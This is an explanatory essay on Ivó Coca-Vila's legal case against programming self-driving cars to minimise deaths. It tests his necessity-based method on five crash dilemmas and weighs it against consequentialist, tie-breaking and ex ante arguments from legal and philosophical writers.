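# Ivó Coca-Vila's case against programming self-driving cars to minimise deaths

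## What problem did Coca-Vila set out to solve?

A self-driving car uses sensors to detect its surroundings and software to predict where nearby people and vehicles will go. It will still crash sometimes, because cars are heavy and fast, and a pedestrian may step out or a truck may leave its lane when no manoeuvre can prevent every collision. The philosophers Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point out that handing control back to the people on board will often not help, because people take too long to switch their attention to the road. So somebody has to decide beforehand what the car will do. A crash algorithm is the rule, set in advance, by which a self-driving car chooses between harms when it cannot avoid them all. Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, observe that a car without an explicit rule will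 still crash, and its general driving software will determine how.

In *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, the criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila (2017) argued against an obvious rule for self-driving cars, that they should cause as few deaths as possible. He thinks the car should respect the legal position of each person in the crash, even when more people die as a result.

Coca-Vila came to the subject from an older problem in criminal law, the collision of duties, in which a person has two legal obligations and can meet only one. His book on it, *La colisión de deberes en Derecho penal* (2016), grew out of his doctoral thesis at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, according to *Introducción*, Lerman and Dias's preface to a journal's special section on the book. He wrote the article on cars soon afterwards, at the University of Freiburg. He is now associate professor at Pompeu Fabra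 and a part-time senior researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law.

### A rule in place of a reflex

Suppose a truck veers towards a human driver, who swerves and kills a cyclist. A criminal court can acquit her without approving of what she did. It can find that the swerve was a reflex she could not control, or that she acted unlawfully but that nobody could fairly blame her. The second finding is an excuse, which applies only to her and does not permit other drivers to do the same. A justification, such as self-defence or necessity, makes an otherwise criminal act lawful.

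The law can't avoid the question that way when a programmer makes the choice long before the crash, because the choice can't be put down to panic. Coca-Vila concludes that the law now needs a general rule for tragic cases, which it has often done without. He seeks a standard of behaviour for the car and leaves aside how to punish a programmer whose car departs from it.

The programmer also doesn't know who the victim will be. Coca-Vila contrasts this with the ancient puzzle of Carneades, in which a shipwrecked sailor saves himself by killing his companion on the plank. The sailor can see the man he kills, whereas the programmer sets a rule for a situation that may never arise. Coca-Vila thinks this makes the rule easier to defend as legitimate.

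Coca-Vila opposes leaving the choice to each manufacturer or owner. He also opposes banning the cars, since he expects them to cut accidents drastically (he cites an estimate of 90 per cent). He doesn't want cars to learn how to behave in emergencies from human drivers, who often act irrationally.

### The five cases

He tests every proposal on the same five situations.

1. The pavement case. The brakes suddenly fail. The car can save its sole occupant only by mounting the pavement, where it will certainly kill a pedestrian.
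2. The cyclist case. The car is travelling at the correct speed on a city road when about ten young adults recklessly start to cross. It swerves towards the hard shoulder to avoid them. Its sensors then pick up an elderly cyclist at the point of impact, whom the crash will almost certainly kill. The passenger will suffer no significant injury whatever happens.
3. The braking-lane case. The passenger will die unless the car turns into an emergency braking lane. Two children are playing in the sand there, and the car will certainly kill them if it hits them.
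4. The tailgating case. A careless pedestrian suddenly crosses the road. If the car brakes, a motorcyclist who is following too closely will die against its rear window. If it doesn't brake, it will run over the pedestrian and the motorcyclist will live.
5. The helmet case. On a motorway, the car is about to hit a motorcyclist without a helmet from behind, and he will die. It can avoid him only by crossing into the next lane and hitting another motorcyclist, whose helmet and modern protective gear will limit his injuries to mild ones. The occupant is safe either way.

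The German jurist Harro Otto devised the tailgating case in the early 1970s, before self-driving cars existed, and his version had a human driver. Together, the cases are hard to resolve with simple rules. Counting deaths doesn't settle the pavement and tailgating cases, because one person dies whatever the car does. Fault also varies between the cases. The pedestrian on the pavement has done nothing wrong, the ten young adults have behaved recklessly, and in the tailgating case both potential victims have been careless.

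### Trolleys and real crashes

Moral philosophers have long discussed dilemmas like this. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway trolley who can stay on course and kill five workmen, or steer onto another track and kill one. In a second case, a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people think the driver may steer away and the surgeon may not operate, though in both cases one person would die instead of five. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, recounts Foot's explanation that the driver faces two negative duties, not to kill one and not to kill five, and may break the weaker. The surgeon would break a negative duty not to kill in order to fulfil a positive duty to give aid.

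The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a bystander at a switch and gave the trolley problem its name. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, insists that the name refers to the puzzle of why such similar cases seem to call for different answers, not to any single scene with a runaway trolley.

Nyholm and Smids doubt that trolley cases can teach car programmers much, for three reasons. First, the bystander in a trolley case decides alone and on the spot, knowing only a handful of facts, whereas lawyers, engineers, manufacturers and citizens can plan a crash algorithm together and consider whatever they think relevant. Second, trolley cases leave out moral and legal responsibility. Third, everyone in a trolley case knows exactly what will happen.

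Nyholm and Smids illustrate the last point with an example. A heavy truck heads for a self-driving car with five passengers, and the car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it could kill an elderly pedestrian. Unlike the decision-maker in a trolley case, the car doesn't know exactly what will happen. It doesn't know exactly how much the truck weighs, whether its driver will brake half a second before impact, how slippery the road is or whether the pedestrian will jump clear. Many people who would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill the pedestrian might accept a 1 per cent chance of killing him.

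In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) cites a remark by Frances Kamm, a leading writer on trolley cases, that the people at risk in those cases are all equally free of blame for the danger. On a real road, one of them may have caused the danger, and it can then seem fair for that person to bear more of the risk.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Coca-Vila. He treats the crash algorithm as a rule made in advance, and he cares a good deal about who caused the danger. But his cases are as free of uncertainty as any trolley case, with people who will "certainly" die. He does count the probability of harm among the things that give an interest its weight, along with the kind of interest and the extent of the harm, but he offers no formula for combining them. He also sets the technology aside to state the ideal legal solution first.

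That leaves him open to the objection that such crashes won't happen. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that if a car were going fast enough for a real dilemma to arise, it probably couldn't be controlled well enough to determine who is hit. Keeling, writing about trolley cases rather than Coca-Vila's article, answers that unreal cases can still be informative. We can learn a lot about real gases from the ideal gas law, even though no gas is ideal.

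He has a more technical reply on risk. Suppose the car doesn't know which of several possible situations $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is in. The best-known rule for such decisions is to choose the action with the highest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(w_i)\,u(x_i)$$

where $cr(w_i)$ is the car's degree of belief that it is in situation $w_i$, and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of what the action would bring about there. Trolley cases, Keeling argues, help us to work out $u$, and we need $u$ whether or not the outcome is certain.

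This seems right, but it suits a consequentialist better than it suits Coca-Vila. Keeling allows $u$ to register moral distinctions such as the one between killing and letting die, but someone who starts from rights may still doubt that averaging is the way to handle them. If it is unlawful to kill the pedestrian for certain, we still need to know how small the chance of killing him must be before it becomes lawful to take it. Only someone who already accepts averaging can use the formula to answer that question.

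Lawlor addresses that question by adding probabilities to the truck example. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90 per cent chance of a collision, which would give each of the five passengers a 40 per cent chance of dying. If it swerves, there is a 10 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, who would then have a 10 per cent chance of dying. Staying in lane therefore carries 1.8 expected deaths and swerving 0.01, but Lawlor would still have the car stay in its lane. He compares swerving to a surgeon imposing a 1 per cent risk of death on a healthy man without his consent to save five patients, which he considers plainly wrong. He would accept only a negligible risk, and he declines to say what counts as negligible. The trolley method can therefore account for risk, but the threshold for acceptable risk remains open for both Lawlor and Coca-Vila.

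### Who may pass a danger on to whom

Coca-Vila asks when the law allows a person in danger to shift that danger onto somebody else. He answers with two principles.

Under the autonomy principle, each person answers for the dangers they create, so a danger can be redirected to whoever created it. If nobody created a misfortune, the person it befalls, whom lawyers call the *dominus*, must bear it unless the law allows someone to shift it elsewhere. The solidarity principle softens this with a limited duty to accept a minor loss so that another person escapes a much greater one.

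Aggressive necessity derives from solidarity and means shifting a danger onto someone who did not cause it. It is lawful only if the interest saved substantially outweighs the one harmed. Section 34 of the German Criminal Code states this condition in nearly the same words. In Coca-Vila's example, a climber who would otherwise die may pull down a mountain hut, because his life far outweighs the owner's property. A shipwrecked man who snatches a lifebuoy from another has no such defence, since the two lives weigh the same.

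Defensive necessity follows from autonomy. It covers acts that redirect a danger onto someone partly responsible for it. The test is reversed, so the act is lawful unless the interest harmed substantially outweighs the one saved. If a man parks on a slope and forgets the handbrake, and his car starts rolling towards a neighbour's bicycle, the neighbour may damage the car to stop it, even if the repair will cost somewhat more than the bicycle. She could not do the same to the car of a stranger who had nothing to do with the danger. Self-defence gives an almost unlimited right to react against someone fully responsible for an attack.

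### The two proposals he opposes

In 2015 the American legal writer Nick Belay proposed that a self-driving car should always put its passengers first. He argued that self-preservation is ethically neutral and that society accepts it. A commercial argument for the same rule is that if people won't buy a car that might sacrifice them, self-driving cars won't spread, and the lives they could have saved will be lost.

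Coca-Vila quickly rejects a rule of pure self-interest. Everyone in the crash has an interest in surviving, so the rule contradicts itself when applied to all of them. And in a legal order built on individual rights, one person's wish to live, however desperate, cannot make it lawful to kill a bystander. He could have added that the rule doesn't help in the cyclist, tailgating and helmet cases, where the passenger isn't in serious danger.

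Coca-Vila's reply to the commercial argument is weaker. He wants the legislature to set the crash algorithm for every car, and he expects buyers to lose their fear once they know that no car will sacrifice them for the benefit of society. But such a law only stops people from buying a self-driving car that favours its occupants more. They can still keep a conventional car, and they may have reason to, since his rule lets the occupant die in the pavement case.

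He focuses more on the lesser-evil principle, the rule that the car should cause the smallest total harm and, where only lives are at stake, the fewest deaths. He lists among its supporters the German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, and Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who have argued for a mandatory ethics setting in all cars. Under this principle, the car in the cyclist case should hit the cyclist, because ten lives outweigh one.

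One of the two main arguments Coca-Vila reports for minimising deaths is that a computer could add up the harms on each side at once, while a driver in an emergency has no time to do so. At most this shows that a car could follow the principle, and even that is doubtful because the car in the truck example lacks so much information.

The other argument is that, for consistency, crashes involving self-driving cars should follow the same principle as conflicts between human beings. Its defenders say that principle is already the lesser evil, because it underlies the defence of necessity. English-speaking criminal lawyers generally accept this reading of the defence, and it has some support in continental Europe. This is much the better of the two arguments, and it depends on why the climber may pull down the hut. If the reason is that a life is worth more than a building, the same reasoning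 would justify a car killing one person to save ten. Coca-Vila thinks the reason is that the owner owes a stranger in need a small sacrifice, a duty that never extends to giving up one's life.

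## Why does he reject minimising deaths, and what do consequentialists answer?

Coca-Vila's first objection is practical. To find the smallest total harm, a programmer must decide what to count on each side and express it all in one unit, and Coca-Vila thinks nobody has settled how to do either. Some criminal lawyers concede that weighing interests gives only rough guidance, which a judge can work with but a programmer can't, because software needs a definite answer.

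Harms are hard to compare when a car must weigh broken legs against deaths. This is much less of a problem where only lives are at stake, because the programmer then only has to count. Coca-Vila also has to compare harms, since his rules on necessity depend on whether one interest substantially outweighs another. He takes the penalties in the criminal code as a guide to how the law ranks life, bodily integrity and property, but accepts that the extent of the harm can reverse that ranking. For example, the owner of a burning shopping centre may have a weightier interest than the people whose movements the firefighters briefly restrict. He gives no formula for combining these factors, so a programmer who follows him will also lack definite answers in close cases.

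Coca-Vila's rules also require facts about fault. The Argentine lawyer Bryan Weber (2021) raised this problem against the scheme in *COVID-19 y conflicto entre deberes jurídico-penales*, though he was writing about triage, the choice of which patients get scarce treatment. Weber considers the scheme better than ordinary interest-weighing, but objects that a doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients cannot find out which of them carelessly caught the virus. The patients may be too ill to explain, or one may lie, and either could die while the doctor investigates. Weber would let the doctor treat either patient, provided she treats one. He calls this neoconsequentialism because he counts the value of the act itself along with its results. His view does not support counting lives, since it leaves the choice free, but his objection about missing facts also applies to cars. A car has even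 less time than a doctor, although its sensors can at least detect that someone is on the pavement.

### Does the law already minimise harm?

In the second step, Coca-Vila points to rules of existing criminal law that he thinks a pure utilitarian can't explain. An owner may destroy her own property on a whim, even if other people could have used it. A woman whom three men are trying to kill may kill all three if nothing less will save her, even though that means three deaths instead of one. And courts punish intentional killing more severely than negligent killing, though the victim dies in both cases.

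That is too quick, because a consequentialist can judge general rules by their effects instead of judging each act separately. She can say that owners usually know best how to use their things, that a strong right of self-defence deters attackers, and that people who intend to kill are more dangerous than people who are careless. Coca-Vila himself points to a fundamental defence of the utilitarian approach, published in 2000 by the Spanish criminal lawyer Fernando Molina Fernández, who treated necessity as a general law from which to build a system of justifications.

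The wording of the German necessity rule is better evidence for Coca-Vila. If the rule's purpose were only to secure the lesser evil, any net gain would be enough, yet the interest saved must *substantially* outweigh the one harmed. A consequentialist can reply that this higher threshold protects against mistakes made in a panic. But even if Coca-Vila's reading is the more natural one, it describes only current law. He wants the legislature to enact a new rule for cars, and the legislature could base it on a different principle.

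### One person's trade-offs

In his third, more philosophical step, he argues that supporters of the lesser-evil principle treat the people in a crash as parts of one "holistic entity", which owns all their interests and wants to keep as many of those interests as possible. A person may sensibly make trade-offs within her own life, such as preferring to lose her car rather than suffer a serious injury. But that preference doesn't explain why the law may take her car to save a stranger.

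Coca-Vila would still often let the stranger have the car, but on grounds of solidarity, as with the climber and the hut. That duty has a limit, whereas adding up interests could always require more of the owner if enough people stood to gain. John Rawls similarly objected in 1971 that utilitarians apply to a whole society a way of choosing that suits one individual.

He used the argument again during the pandemic, in *Triaje y colisión de deberes jurídico-penal* (Coca Vila, 2021). There he criticised the German criminal lawyer Elisa Hoven, who wanted doctors to be able to consider a patient's life expectancy. Hoven observed that if we could buy time, we would pay more for fifty years than for five. He grants that most people may value their own years that way, but replies that this doesn't oblige a patient with five years left to accept death so that somebody else can have fifty.

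This is a good argument against assuming that one person's gain makes up for another's loss. But it doesn't show that the number of people who lose is irrelevant, because someone could accept the argument and still think ten deaths are worse than one.

### One life against a hundred

Coca-Vila rejects minimising deaths because he thinks the law may neither rank lives nor add them up. In his view, an ailing old man's life is worth the same as a Nobel prize winner's, and one life is worth the same as a hundred. In the cyclist case, he asks why the old man's right to defend himself should depend on how many people have put him in danger.

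The ban on ranking matters there because the cyclist is elderly and the ten pedestrians are young, and some writers would count his age against him. The British philosopher John Harris argued that everyone should have a fair chance to live for about seventy years. On his view, death at eighty is a misfortune, but death at thirty is also unfair. The criminal lawyers Tatjana Hörnle and Wolfgang Wohlers have left room for a similar preference for children in self-driving car crashes. In his triage article, Coca-Vila answers that the Spanish constitution protects a right to life, not a right to a particular number of years.

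The ban on adding is more controversial. Coca-Vila does not refuse to compare harms. He compares them one person at a time and rejects only aggregation, the adding up of different people's interests so that together they outweigh one person's. Let $h_i$ be the strength of person $i$'s interest in avoiding harm, and let $A$ and $B$ be the two groups the car could hit. Someone who minimises total harm compares

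$$\sum_{i \in A} h_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{j \in B} h_j$$

whereas Coca-Vila, though he doesn't use symbols, in effect compares

$$\max_{i \in A} h_i \quad \text{with} \quad \max_{j \in B} h_j.$$

Legal standing then determines how much larger one side must be. *Ethics of Self-driving Cars* cites Coca-Vila as an example of relying solely on deontology, the view that duties and rights can make an act wrong even when it has the best results. Deontology is his starting point, but he still gives results a good deal of weight in his comparisons.

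In Coca-Vila's example, a thousand bathers each want to avoid a jellyfish sting while one swimmer is drowning. No single sting is nearly as bad as a death, so the swimmer's claim prevails however many bathers there are. Coca-Vila refers to the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who in 1998 imagined a man receiving painful electric shocks in the transmitter room of a television station. The staff can free him at once only by interrupting a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon says they must interrupt it, however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint as serious as the man's.

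Most people agree about the jellyfish, but it is much harder to agree when the harms are equally grave. In 1977 the American philosopher John Taurek defended the more radical position that even then the numbers should not decide who is saved. In his example, one man needs the whole of a drug to survive, and five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. He reasoned that each of the five would lose only his own life, so none of them would suffer a greater loss than the one man would if he died. Coca-Vila cites Taurek only in a note on lotteries, but his own claim that one life equals a hundred is close to a legal version of Taurek's view.

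Coca-Vila's method has an awkward consequence when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a car must expose either one person to a 50 per cent risk of death or a hundred people to a 40 per cent risk each, and nobody has a better legal claim than anyone else. The first course has 0.5 expected deaths and the second has 40. Yet the method favours exposing the hundred, because Coca-Vila counts the probability of harm as part of an interest's weight, which gives the single person the strongest individual interest. He could say that 50 and 40 per cent are close enough to be equal, but he would then have to treat the two courses as evenly matched, which is hardly easier to accept.

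### Can numbers count without a super-person?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit replied to Taurek in 1978. He agreed that nobody suffers the sum of five people's losses, but denied that this makes the sum irrelevant. He argued that if we give equal weight to saving each person, saving more people counts for more. A doctor with five patients has five reasons to act, one for each patient.

If Parfit is right, Coca-Vila needs a further argument to get from "there is no holistic entity" to "lives do not add up". He can still insist that every reason must be addressed to a particular person. One reply consistent with this requirement is the tie-breaking argument, which Scanlon proposed in the same discussion of aggregation that Coca-Vila cites for the drowning swimmer. Rahul Kumar defended the argument in 2001.

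Suppose a lifeguard can rescue either Ana and Carlos together or Beatriz alone. Ana's claim and Beatriz's balance each other. If the lifeguard still chooses as she pleases or tosses a coin, she decides just as she would have if Carlos had not been there, and he can object that she has given his life no weight. On this view, she can give it weight only by letting it break the tie and saving Ana and Carlos.

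Coca-Vila rejects the tie-breaking argument in a note, asking whom Carlos breaks the tie against. He says Carlos's presence might count against some super-person who owned all three lives, but it can't count against Beatriz, because her legal status is the same with or without him. Michael Otsuka had already made a similar objection to Scanlon in 2000. He argued that Carlos's claim on its own only equals Beatriz's, so it seems to win only when we group it with Ana's.

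I doubt that this disposes of the tie-breaker.

Beatriz has no right to have the lifeguard swim to her, since Coca-Vila lets the lifeguard leave her to save just Ana. A duty to save the two would deprive her only of the chance of being chosen. A better answer for Coca-Vila is that a coin toss does give Carlos's life weight, because it gives him the same even chance as the others. The dispute is then about whether treating people equally means giving them equal chances or counting each person as an additional reason to save their group.

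The tie-breaker also supports much less than the lesser-evil principle, because it applies only when the two sides are otherwise equal. If the car in the pavement case carries three passengers, there is no tie to break, since the pedestrian has nothing to do with the danger and the passengers would need a substantially greater interest to justify shifting it onto him. Someone could therefore accept Kumar's argument and still hold that the car should stay off the pavement.

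### Choosing the rule before the crash

Gogoll and Müller, writing before Coca-Vila's article appeared, defend minimising deaths without requiring anyone to add up lives. They argue that letting owners choose their own car's ethics setting would create a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner is safer in a car that puts its occupants first, whatever the other owners do. But if everyone buys such a car, more people die and everyone runs a higher risk than if all cars minimised deaths. Making the death-minimising setting mandatory would therefore benefit even the people who wouldn't choose it.

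This is an ex ante argument: minimising deaths is fair because, before anyone knows who will be in the crash, it lowers everyone's risk. Suppose a car must hit either a group of ten people or one person standing alone, and all eleven are blameless. (In Coca-Vila's cyclist case the ten caused the danger, and he would send the car towards them for that reason.) Someone who is equally likely to be in any of the eleven places faces these risks:

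| Rule | Her chance of dying |
|---|---|
| Spare the ten | 1/11, about 9 per cent |
| Toss a coin | ½ × 1/11 + ½ × 10/11 = 1/2 |
| Spare the one | 10/11, about 91 per cent |

She would choose the first rule purely for her own sake, and so would the other ten. Nobody has to compare her death with anyone else's, so the objection about a holistic entity doesn't apply.

The assumption of equal chances is somewhat plausible on the roads. An article in ERCIM News, a European computing magazine, points out that the same person may be a pedestrian in the morning, a cyclist during the day and a passenger in an autonomous cab in the evening.

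But the same arithmetic would also permit Foot's surgeon to kill one healthy person for organs that would save five. Suppose five of six people will need organs, and nobody yet knows which five. Each person's risk of dying is 1/6 if surgeons may kill the healthy one and 5/6 if they may not. A defender can answer that patients would avoid hospitals, or that people care about control over their bodies as well as their chances of survival. If she gives the second answer, though, she must allow that people may also care about more than survival on the road. Lawlor, in his case against swerving, stresses the importance of safe spaces. A pedestrian might accept a slightly higher overall risk in return for a pavement that no car will mount to save other people.

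In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White also oppose the argument. They classify it as contractarian because it starts from each person's rational self-interest and looks for a rule that everyone could accept.

### Justifying the rule to the person who dies

Coca-Vila answers this kind of reasoning in his dispute with Hoven. She appealed to the veil of ignorance, Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing their own position in it. She argued that rational people behind the veil would want doctors to save as many patients as possible.

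Coca-Vila replies that a rule must be justified to the actual person it disadvantages. It's no use telling a man born with a serious lung disease that he would have agreed to be passed over if he hadn't known about his lungs. He thinks Hoven doesn't explain why an imaginary choice should bind real citizens, or why maximising would be the rational choice. He also cites other critics who fear her approach would discriminate against minorities.

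The reply works better in a hospital than on the road, because a doctor can see both patients and the ignorance is a pretence. A programmer really doesn't know who will be in the crash, and Coca-Vila himself thought this made a crash algorithm easier to legitimise. Still, road users know something about themselves, such as whether they nearly always cycle alone.

In the example of the eleven people, let $p$ be a person's chance of being the one on her own if she is caught up in such a crash. Her risk of death is $p$ if the car spares the ten and 1/2 if it tosses a coin, so sparing the ten is better for her if $p$ is below 1/2. The argument can therefore hold even when people's chances differ quite a lot from an equal 1/11. But a habitual lone cyclist for whom $p$ is 0.8 would do better with the coin.

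Telling a lone cyclist that self-driving cars make the roads safer for her too won't persuade her, since she would get that benefit under either rule. Gogoll and Müller noticed that their setting might encourage people to share cars, or even to pay companions to ride with them, though they thought paying companions was very unlikely to matter. The cyclist can't protect herself that way. Unless the legislature offers her something else, such as separate cycle lanes, the ex ante argument gives most people a reason to accept the rule but gives her none. This seriously weakens the argument, because its attraction was that it appealed to everyone's own interest.

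Coca-Vila's demand has the opposite weakness, because it could rule out policies that almost everyone accepts. Imagine a vaccine that kills one person in every million who take it and saves a hundred. We cannot justify it to the person it kills by saying that she benefited. The best available justification is that it lowered her risk when she took it, which is an ex ante argument. Coca-Vila relies on a similar argument when he opposes a ban on self-driving cars on the grounds that they will drastically reduce accidents. Some people will presumably die in crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

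Coca-Vila could reply with a distinction from his triage article, between the general distribution of medical resources and the choice between particular patients. He notes that maximising benefits is widely accepted in the first, but denies that this settles the second. A crash algorithm doesn't fit neatly into either category. The legislature would adopt it in advance for people whom nobody can name, and the car would then apply it to the particular people its sensors detect.

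Coca-Vila could instead narrow the demand so that it forbids only directing a danger at someone it would otherwise have missed, unless the law can justify doing so to that person. This would allow vaccination, because the person who runs the risk also gets the protection, and it would allow ordinary traffic. The pedestrian on the pavement would still be protected, however many passengers could be saved by hitting him. But the narrower demand gives no reason to ignore numbers when the same danger already threatens both groups and neither has a better claim to escape it. In that case, the tie-breaker and the ex ante argument both favour saving the larger group, while Coca-Vila would still draw lots.

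## What should the car do instead?

Coca-Vila doesn't set out his method as a list, but he works through the cases with four questions.

1. Is somebody responsible for the danger? If so, the car should direct the harm at that person, within the limits of self-defence or defensive necessity.
2. If nobody is responsible, who is the *dominus* and so has to bear the harm by default?
3. Would shifting the harm save an interest that substantially outweighs the one it damages, comparing one person with one other person?
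4. If nobody has a better claim than anyone else, the car draws lots.

His verdicts differ from those of a rule that counts only deaths in two of the five cases.

| Case | His verdict | Counting only deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Stay on the road; the occupant dies | Indifferent, one death either way |
| Cyclist | Hit the ten young adults | Hit the cyclist |
| Braking lane | Enter the lane; two children die | Stay out; the passenger dies |
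| Tailgating | Choose at random | Indifferent, one death either way |
| Helmet | Hit the rider with the helmet; nobody dies | The same |

The pavement case is the easiest for Coca-Vila. Nobody caused the brake failure, so the occupant it threatens has to bear the danger. The occupant could pass that danger to the pedestrian only if his interest substantially outweighed hers, and one life doesn't outweigh another. Coca-Vila adds in a note that the occupant freely chose to travel by car and must accept some of the consequences.

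The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio reaches much the same conclusion using the Anglo-American law of necessity, though he wasn't replying to Coca-Vila. He thinks the law requires greater care with cars because they are dangerous machines, and that a car should probably avoid a pedestrian even if its passengers will die.

Coca Vila (2017), in *La colisión entre razones de obligación en Derecho penal*, argues that special duties of protection count only when a comparison between the people in danger doesn't settle the matter. A father must save his son from drowning before he saves a stranger, but he may not kill a stranger to save his son. So even if a carmaker owes its customers special protection, the occupant's contract with it doesn't justify saving him at the pedestrian's expense. The contract might favour him if their claims were otherwise equal, but none of the five cases involves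 equal claims between a passenger and someone outside the car.

Santoni de Sio considers a similar argument from *United States v. Holmes* (1842), in which sailors threw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat. The judge told the jury that the sailors still owed the passengers a duty of protection. Santoni de Sio doubts that this argument helps carmakers, because a sailor who honours the duty risks his own life, whereas a carmaker would protect its customers by putting strangers at risk.

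### Who has to bear the harm?

Criminal lawyers usually take the *dominus* to be the person the danger will hit if nobody intervenes. Coca-Vila thinks this is sometimes wrong and gives an example.

A lorry is running out of control down a hill towards a man who is parking his SUV. Behind the SUV, two children are playing ball in the middle of the road. The man has seen them, but he drives off, and the lorry kills them. If he had stayed, he and the lorry driver would have suffered serious injuries, but everyone would have lived.

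Coca-Vila finds it unacceptable to hold the man in the SUV guilty of a double homicide for driving out of the lorry's path, even though this shifted the danger onto two blameless children. The man only moved his own car, as anyone may, and the children had no right to keep him there as a shield. He would be guilty if we looked only at the lorry's path, because he would then be the *dominus*, the person to whom the danger belonged.

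He therefore identifies the *dominus* in three stages. The law first establishes where the harm will foreseeably fall, which here is on the SUV. It then considers what everybody near the danger may lawfully do and can be expected to do, such as driving away. It decides who must bear the harm only after that. So the children were the *domini* from the start, and the man did not shift the harm onto them.

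An emergency plan can set the expected move even where there is no legal duty to make it. In an example Coca-Vila takes from the German criminal lawyer Günther Jakobs, a signalman merely carries out the railway's emergency plan when he switches a train to a side track to prevent a head-on collision, and a disoriented passenger standing on that track dies.

It is harder to say what people expect on an ordinary road. Coca-Vila thinks a driver who has lost control in the third lane of a motorway may not cross to the first and hit somebody else, because people rely on lanes to know where to expect vehicles. But if a car is heading for a group of people walking on the road, and it can still steer but can't stop, they are all *domini*, so steering towards one of them instead of another doesn't shift the danger to an outsider. He admits that these situations won't always be easy to tell apart.

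### Does this settle the braking-lane case?

Most continental criminal lawyers would keep the car out of the emergency braking lane. They would say that the passenger is the one in danger and that the car may not kill two blameless children to save him. Coca-Vila's three stages lead him to the opposite conclusion. People expect a car with failed brakes to use the lane, so anyone in it is a *dominus* from the outset. The children could make the passenger bear the harm only if their interest substantially outweighed his. Coca-Vila compares one life with one life, so it doesn't, and the car must turn into the lane.

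This is his least convincing verdict. People expect a car in trouble to use an *empty* braking lane, but it is far from obvious that they expect it to turn into the lane after its sensors have detected two children there. Calling that turn "expected" comes close to assuming it is permissible.

The SUV example doesn't help much either. The man in the SUV avoided somebody else's lorry, but in the braking lane the passenger's own car runs the children over. The signalman is a closer parallel because he actively sent the train towards the person who died. But he was preventing a collision between two trains, and his plan might look less innocent if it required him to kill two people to save one.

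A further difficulty is that the legislature could create new expectations. If it required every car to minimise deaths, and everybody knew this, people would expect a car to swerve towards a lone pedestrian if that would save five others. On the three-stage test, the lone pedestrian might then be the *dominus* from the outset, and the rule that Coca-Vila opposes would be lawful because of the expectations it had created.

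Coca-Vila can answer that the second stage admits only lawful moves, so a plan has to be legitimate before anyone can rely on it. But then something other than people's expectations has to make the plan legitimate. A better defence of the braking lane is that it protects everyone who travels by car and places almost no burden on people on foot, since they can easily stay out of it. That is close to an ex ante argument. It is a good reason to build the lane, but a weaker one to use it when the car detects children playing there.

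### Hitting the people at fault

In the cyclist case, responsibility decides the outcome, so the question of the *dominus* doesn't arise. The ten young adults created the danger by carelessly breaking a traffic rule. They weren't attacking the cyclist, so this isn't self-defence, but their partial responsibility is enough for defensive necessity. They could make the cyclist bear the harm only if their interest substantially outweighed his. Coca-Vila compares the cyclist with each of them in turn and finds the interests equal, so the car must steer back towards the ten.

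If Coca-Vila compares interests one person at a time, he should compare fault that way too. Perhaps nine of the young adults ran into the road and the tenth only followed to pull a friend back. If she wasn't careless, her claim is as good as the cyclist's. Coca-Vila's verdict depends on treating the young adults as equally negligent.

A car could not easily make such distinctions. It might detect from a map and a traffic signal that somebody is crossing in the wrong place, but negligence also depends on who they are and why they are there. Suppose the ten were small children, too young to be at fault. The car would then have to identify the *dominus*. People probably expect a car to swerve onto the hard shoulder to avoid children, and that would count against the cyclist, whose life could therefore depend on the age of the people in the road.

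In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reports that current systems cannot reliably detect age and cannot always count the people involved. Being unable to count people is also a problem for a rule that minimises deaths. Hölzer thinks cars should by default brake rather than swerve. In the cyclist case, a car that braked in its lane would spare the cyclist without having to judge anyone's fault.

Santoni de Sio objects to using fault at all. In an English civil case, *Goddard and Walker v Greenwood* (2003), the court held a pedestrian who had crossed against the lights 80 per cent liable for his own injuries, but the driver still had to pay the rest. In a criminal trial, the victim's carelessness is generally no defence unless it was the sole proximate cause of the death. Santoni de Sio concludes that nobody should program a car to prefer hitting people who cross on red or ride without a helmet.

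This doesn't quite refute Coca-Vila. Under the English and American rules, a careless pedestrian keeps her claim against a careless driver. In the cyclist case, the car is travelling at the correct speed, and the choice is between hitting the pedestrians and hitting a third person who has done nothing wrong. A driver may owe careful driving to both and still have to decide which to hit.

Santoni de Sio would probably spare the cyclist for a different reason. He argues that a car should not be designed to involve pedestrians or cyclists whom the accident would otherwise have missed, even to save people already in danger. That principle also seems to keep the car out of the braking lane. It gives the same answer as Coca-Vila in the pavement and cyclist cases without requiring an inquiry into fault, and it avoids the verdict that is hardest to defend.

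### Is it worse to act than to let something happen?

Most continental lawyers resolve these conflicts more simply. If a duty to act and a duty to refrain protect equal interests, they give priority to the duty to refrain. So a surgeon may not take a kidney from somebody in the waiting room to save the patient on the operating table.

Coca-Vila uses Otto's tailgating case against the rule that a duty to refrain comes before a duty to act. To save the pedestrian, the car must brake, which is an act and will kill the motorcyclist. Under the rule, the car must therefore run the pedestrian over, and whoever programmed it to brake has committed unlawful homicide. Even defenders of the rule try to avoid this conclusion. One says the car has a duty to maintain its speed, so that both duties require action. Another turns the duty to brake into a prohibition. Coca-Vila objects that this only relabels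 the problem.

He has three arguments of his own:

- Any duty to act can be rephrased as a prohibition, and the reverse.
- A mother who starves her child is as guilty as one who strangles him.
- The high threshold for aggressive necessity comes from the limits of solidarity. It doesn't show that acting is worse than omitting, because a lifeguard also needs a substantially weightier reason before he may abandon a swimmer he has a duty to save.

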